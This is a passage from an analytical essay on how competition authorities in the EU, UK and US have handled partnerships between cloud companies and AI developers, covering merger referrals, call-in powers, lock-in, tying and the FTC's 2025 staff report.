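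Carugati's wider definition of a concentration could still have an indirect effect by allowing Germany to refer deals that give a company competitively significant influence but not control. Germany cannot refer these deals now, even if the Bundeskartellamt has the power to review them, because Article 22 covers only concentrations as the EUMR defines them. For acqui-hires such as Inflection, which already count as concentrations, the thresholds are the main problem.

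### Call-in powers and later reforms

Many member states have responded to Illumina by adopting or considering call-in powers. A state that can call in a deal has jurisdiction over it and so may be able to refer it to the Commission. According to the European Competition Network's *Joint Statement on the Implementation of Merger Call-In Mechanisms* (2026), nine EU states had such powers in June 2026: Bulgaria, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Sweden. Another 12, including France and the Netherlands, were considering them. Germany was on neither list, though the law firm Luther describes a debate there about giving the Bundeskartellamt call-in powers.

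Call-in powers usually have time limits. In Italy, the authority has six months after a deal closes to demand notification. If that period is counted from March 2024, it had nearly expired for the Inflection deal when the court decided Illumina.

Italy did use its call-in power on another AI deal, chipmaker Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai. It referred the deal to the Commission, which approved it in December 2024. Nvidia has challenged the Commission's decision to accept the referral, arguing among other things that it violates legal certainty and equal treatment. The case was still pending in February 2026, according to Kirkland & Ellis (2026). If Nvidia wins, call-in powers could become much less useful for bringing small deals to the Commission, although national authorities could still review such deals themselves. Carugati notes that the Commission has acknowledged the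 uncertainty this use of call-in powers creates for companies.

In January 2025 the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, opened a consultation on a call-in power and on compulsory notification for certain powerful companies. It later dropped compulsory notification, which Carugati had called unnecessary and disproportionate, but kept working on the call-in power. According to Global Law Experts (2026), a law of May 2026 raised France's ordinary notification thresholds with effect from 1 September. More deals will therefore fall outside French merger control until France adopts a call-in power, and since the Illumina judgment, France cannot refer those deals to the Commission.

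UK policy has moved towards more predictable and less interventionist merger control. Goodwin (2026) describes 2025 as "a year of recalibration", following the sudden replacement of the CMA's chair. In January 2026 the government consulted on changing the share-of-supply and material influence tests to make it clearer which deals the CMA can review. A narrower test of material influence would bring UK law closer to the EU standard that Carugati criticized in 2023.

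Large technology companies have continued to hire teams from AI start-ups. The Logic groups Inflection with deals involving Adept, Character AI and Covariant, all of which continued as independent companies under new management. There is no known published EU, UK or German merger decision on those three deals. In late July 2025 Olivier Guersent, then about to retire as head of the Commission's competition department, said acqui-hires might soon face the scrutiny they had previously avoided (Foo, 2025, *Big Tech's acquihire deals face regulatory scrutiny, outgoing EU antitrust official says*). Carugati made much the same forecast the following month.

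## Competition harms and the tools outside merger control

An AI partnership that escapes merger review can still harm competition. In his 2023 paper, Carugati examined several practices that could cause such harm. For most of them, he asked whether a cloud company could engage in the practice, whether it would gain from it, and how competitors would be affected. He also gave a possible benefit of each practice.

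Carugati had not seen the contracts, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later obtained them. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over agreements and internal documents about their three partnerships. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), is the best public evidence on the terms. The staff withheld many details, often including which company a document came from, and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

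### Concentration, switching and self-preferencing

The broadest harm is growing concentration in cloud computing. AI developers bring their customers with them to Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which already benefit from their scale. Carugati worried that this would make it harder for smaller cloud companies to enter the market or grow. He also thought that a market with few sellers is more prone to abuse and collusion. He did not predict how far concentration would go, since AI is only part of what cloud companies sell. His 2025 Outlook noted that AI had not yet had much effect on competition between cloud companies, although the CMA expected it to, according to PPC Land.

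A shortage of chips could speed this up. Carugati feared that a dominant chip supplier might favour the largest clouds, and that developers who went there during a shortage would stay after it ended. But large cloud companies can also put new chips to use quickly. FTC staff found a 2023 document in which one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short bursts and could not commit to long contracts. The document is evidence of a shortage, but not of a plan to exclude anyone.

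Obstacles to switching are a more direct harm. A cloud company sets the technical requirements for running a model on its servers, so it can make leaving difficult, and it has a reason to, because a developer that leaves may take its customers along. In *The Generative AI Challenges for Competition Authorities*, Carugati added that a company that has built infrastructure for one partner will want to recover the cost. Other clouds then lose the chance to compete for that developer. He weighed this harm against the investment that such ties encourage.

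The FTC's evidence is strongest on this point. Citing press reports, FTC staff wrote that Anthropic had committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud, more than the $2.55 billion Google had invested in Anthropic. Anthropic had also agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. At least one contract effectively prevented a developer from releasing a new model through its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud.

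Moving between clouds also takes time. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later. But large spending commitments do not always tie a developer to a single cloud. Anthropic made such commitments to two competing cloud providers.

Self-preferencing means that a company favours its own products over those of others on a platform it runs. Amazon's Bedrock service offers customers Amazon's own models and models from Anthropic, Cohere and Meta. Amazon could promote its own models to sell more of them, and competing developers might then lose customers even if their models were better. Carugati accepted that a cloud company may also improve its service by favouring its own products. According to the FTC staff, at least one cloud company tracked how often customers used its own models and those of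 others, and based business decisions on the figures. That is ordinary business practice, but a company that wanted to favour its own models could also use the figures to do so.

Carugati doubted that cloud companies would misuse the data that AI developers store with them. A cloud company could use the data to build competing products, but it would risk its reputation and the developers' business, which he thought were probably worth more.

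Carugati's argument is weaker for AI developers that partner with a cloud company than for ordinary cloud customers. The FTC reported that at least one cloud company had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. A developer that has agreed to such access has less reason to treat it as a breach of trust, and one that has also committed billions of dollars to that cloud cannot easily leave.

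### Tying and bundling

Tying means requiring customers who want one product to take another as well. In Carugati's example, the products are an AI model, a cloud service, and either office software or an operating system.

In the earlier example of the invented companies Nimbus and Larch, suppose that Nimbus has a modest share of the cloud market but makes the office software that nearly every business uses. Larch's models run only on Nimbus's cloud. A small software firm wants to sell an add-in that summarises contracts inside Nimbus's word processor.

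1. Nimbus requires or strongly encourages makers of add-ins to use Larch's models.
2. The firm has little choice, because its customers all work in Nimbus's software.
3. Larch's models are not available anywhere else, so the firm also has to use Nimbus's cloud.
4. Competing AI developers lose the firm's business, and so do the clouds that host them.

Nimbus's cloud gains customers because of its office software, even if the cloud is no cheaper or better than others. But add-ins may work more smoothly if they all use an AI model that Nimbus has fitted to its software.

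Carugati did not accuse Microsoft of doing this, but Microsoft was in a similar position to Nimbus in 2023. It sold Office and Windows and was the only company that could host OpenAI's models. If Larch's models were available on several clouds, the third step would fail, because the firm could use them without renting from Nimbus. Competing AI developers would still lose out, so non-exclusive hosting protects other clouds more than it protects those developers.

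In what Carugati calls pure bundling, a cloud company supplies an AI model only together with its cloud, so the model draws customers to the cloud. In 2023, he thought this was unlikely to do much harm because no AI developer was dominant and the CMA had counted 160 foundation models, the large general models on which other products are built. If one developer became dominant, its customers might get faster service from a cloud designed for its models but lose the chance to use another cloud.

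The number of models is weak evidence of competition, because customers may use only a few of them. In the Commission staff's policy brief *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds*, Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori (2024) proposed measures of market share other than revenue, such as the number of users or the amount of data a model processes. They reasoned that revenue may be a poor indicator of market power while many models earn little money.

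### What antitrust rules can reach

Without a merger, an authority has to prove either abuse of a dominant position (Article 102) or an agreement that restricts competition (Article 101).

| Harm | Possible rule | What an authority would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Growing concentration | None by itself | Winning customers is lawful, so there must be some other wrongdoing |
| Obstacles to switching | Article 102; Article 101 for an exclusivity clause | Dominance in cloud services, or an exclusivity clause that shuts out competitors |
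| Self-preferencing | Article 102 | Dominance of the company that runs the platform |
| Tying | Article 102 | Dominance in office software or operating systems |
| Bundling | Article 102 | Dominance in AI models |

Tying is probably the easiest of these harms to challenge, because the company need not be dominant in cloud services. There are also precedents in the Commission's actions against Microsoft for tying products to Windows, over its media player in 2004 and its web browser in 2009.

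Carugati thought a case based on dominance in cloud services was unlikely. He cited French estimates that in 2021 Amazon had 47% of the revenue from infrastructure and platform services, Microsoft 17% and Google 8%. Amazon's share in France was not far below the 50% at which EU courts generally presume dominance, but Carugati noted that cloud market shares are hard to measure.

Article 101 does not require dominance. Carugati gives the example of a cloud company and an AI developer agreeing to limit the technical development of AI. An exclusivity clause is a more realistic target, but such clauses are often lawful, and an authority would have to weigh the harm to competitors against the investment the clause encourages.

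Antitrust rules are less useful for making services compatible. An authority can order compatibility only in exceptional circumstances, for example when a dominant company refuses access to something its competitors cannot do without. Carugati therefore looked to the EU's Data Act, which requires cloud companies to make switching easier. It was unclear how far this duty covered AI services, and he wanted the Commission to clarify this. He also warned that detailed standards could make services more alike and reduce innovation, so he would limit them to basic functions.

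The DMA may soon become more relevant. It bans gatekeepers from using their business customers' data to compete with them, but Carugati noted in 2023 that the Commission had not designated any cloud service. In June 2026 the Commission said that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should be designated (EUbusiness, *Microsoft, Amazon Cloud face new scrutiny under EU internet rules*, 2026). Hale still described this as a possibility in early December (*Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way...*, 2026). Designation would make it riskier for either company to train its own models on a partner's data. It is less clear how the ban would apply to data that a developer shares under a separate partnership contract.

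### The Commission's questions about exclusivity

In March 2024, while its merger inquiry was still open, the Commission sent formal requests for information to several large technology companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and TikTok. After reviewing the replies, it sent further questions about the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI. Vestager announced the further questions in the June 2024 speech reposted by IEU Monitoring and said the Commission wanted to know whether certain exclusivity clauses could harm competitors. Fortune reported that the Commission was also questioning Microsoft's rivals.

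In September 2024 Kowalski and colleagues wrote that the Commission was still looking into such partnerships under antitrust rules. One risk they listed was that a large company might reserve its computing power for one AI developer or offer it to others on worse terms. They thought partnerships without exclusive rights could be good for competition, which is close to Carugati's view.

There is no publicly known formal case against Microsoft and OpenAI over these clauses, and the Commission has not announced that it has dropped the matter. The two companies loosened their exclusive terms in January 2025, and Microsoft gave up more of its rights that October. The Commission's questions may have encouraged these changes, but OpenAI also needed more computing power than Microsoft was supplying. Without a decision, other companies do not know which exclusivity clauses the Commission would consider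 unlawful.

### Acting quickly or studying first

Carugati's advice on timing changed within a few weeks. In December 2023 he expected AI use to soar and thought the risks would probably materialise soon. Customers who became tied to one cloud might stay tied to it for a long time. He therefore urged the Commission to intervene quickly with tools such as interim measures, which are orders a company must follow during an investigation. He also proposed changes to the law, including the wider definition of a merger.

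In early 2024 Carugati advised authorities to study the markets before using formal powers or seeking new ones. He told them to "resist the call for quick intervention", apparently because he thought fear of being criticised for doing too little might lead them to act too soon.

The two positions are mostly consistent on new laws. Carugati had already asked for market studies in December 2023, and he had doubted that the wider definition of a merger would be worthwhile. The positions are harder to reconcile on enforcement. Interim measures are a formal power, and an authority that waits for a market study before using them will not act quickly. Carugati's priorities for study in 2024 were chips and cloud computing, the same markets in which he had just warned of imminent risks.

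Authorities could combine the two by using existing powers quickly against a specific suspected infringement and studying the market before asking for new powers. EU law already supports this approach. The Commission can impose interim measures only if it finds an infringement at first sight and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition, so a general worry about AI partnerships would not be enough. Carugati did not make this distinction in 2024, and his wording suggests that authorities should wait before using existing powers as well.

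In June 2026 the Commission used interim measures in an AI case, ordering Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for competing AI assistants while it investigated the company, according to EUbusiness' *Meta must restore access to WhatsApp to AI rivals, says EU* (2026). The case does not concern a partnership. It resembles a hypothetical Carugati gave in 2024, in which Microsoft keeps competitors of its Copilot assistant out of Windows and Office. In such a case the Commission can identify a particular act and order the company to reverse it. Interim measures would be harder to design for a partnership, because its effects may come from many contract terms over several years.

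### The dispute over evidence

PPC Land paraphrased the Outlook as finding no harm in partnerships. The International Center for Law & Economics, a US research centre, also sees little evidence of harm. Law firms tend to describe the reviews as having found no problems. Linklaters' *Antitrust enforcement in the age of AI* describes the UK and EU reviews as all ending in "unconditional clearance".

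Authorities published an assessment of harm for only one of the five deals, the hiring of Inflection's staff. The lack of findings of harm is a good reason not to assume that partnerships are harmful, but it does not show that they are safe.

The FTC's study does not settle the matter either. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the press release that the report showed how partnerships can create lock-in and deprive start-ups of key inputs. But the staff described these effects only as possibilities to watch, and wrote that analyzing the effect on competition was beyond the report's scope.

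Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, supported publishing the contract terms in the FTC study but objected to the section on possible effects. He argued that a study of three partnerships, completed within a year, could not support broad conclusions about the industry. He is right about the study's limits, but an authority could use the spending commitments and data access it documented to start an investigation. Ferguson himself wanted the FTC to make sure that large technology companies did not control AI developers in order to blunt a competitive threat.

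Josef Drexl and Daria Kim, of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, are more worried than Carugati and argue that partnerships may discourage innovation. The FTC documents contain some support for this. Executives at one cloud company agreed that it made little sense to pay for AI development again after investing in a partner. If the company would otherwise have built its own models, the partnership removed a competitor. But another document described a partnership as a bridge that would help a cloud company learn to build competitive models of its own. Partnerships may therefore reduce or increase the number of companies developing advanced AI, and the documents do not show which effect is larger.

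One argument from Stanford is that merger control is the wrong framework for these deals. The FTC's evidence partly supports this, because many potentially harmful terms are in supply and licensing contracts and may change several times after the investment. Authorities can apply antitrust rules as those terms change, while merger review generally examines a deal once. Carugati's 2023 advice to rely on existing antitrust rules and regulation fits this argument, though merger control can prevent tying before it begins.

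Authorities are still gathering evidence. Bologa (2026) reported in *AI Antitrust* in December that regulators on both sides of the Atlantic were investigating the risk that companies could monopolise key parts of the AI supply chain. A useful investigation of partnerships would check whether developers with exclusive terms paid more for computing, released fewer competing products or found it harder to switch cloud providers than developers without such terms. The FTC could not make that comparison because it collected documents only from companies inside the three partnerships.
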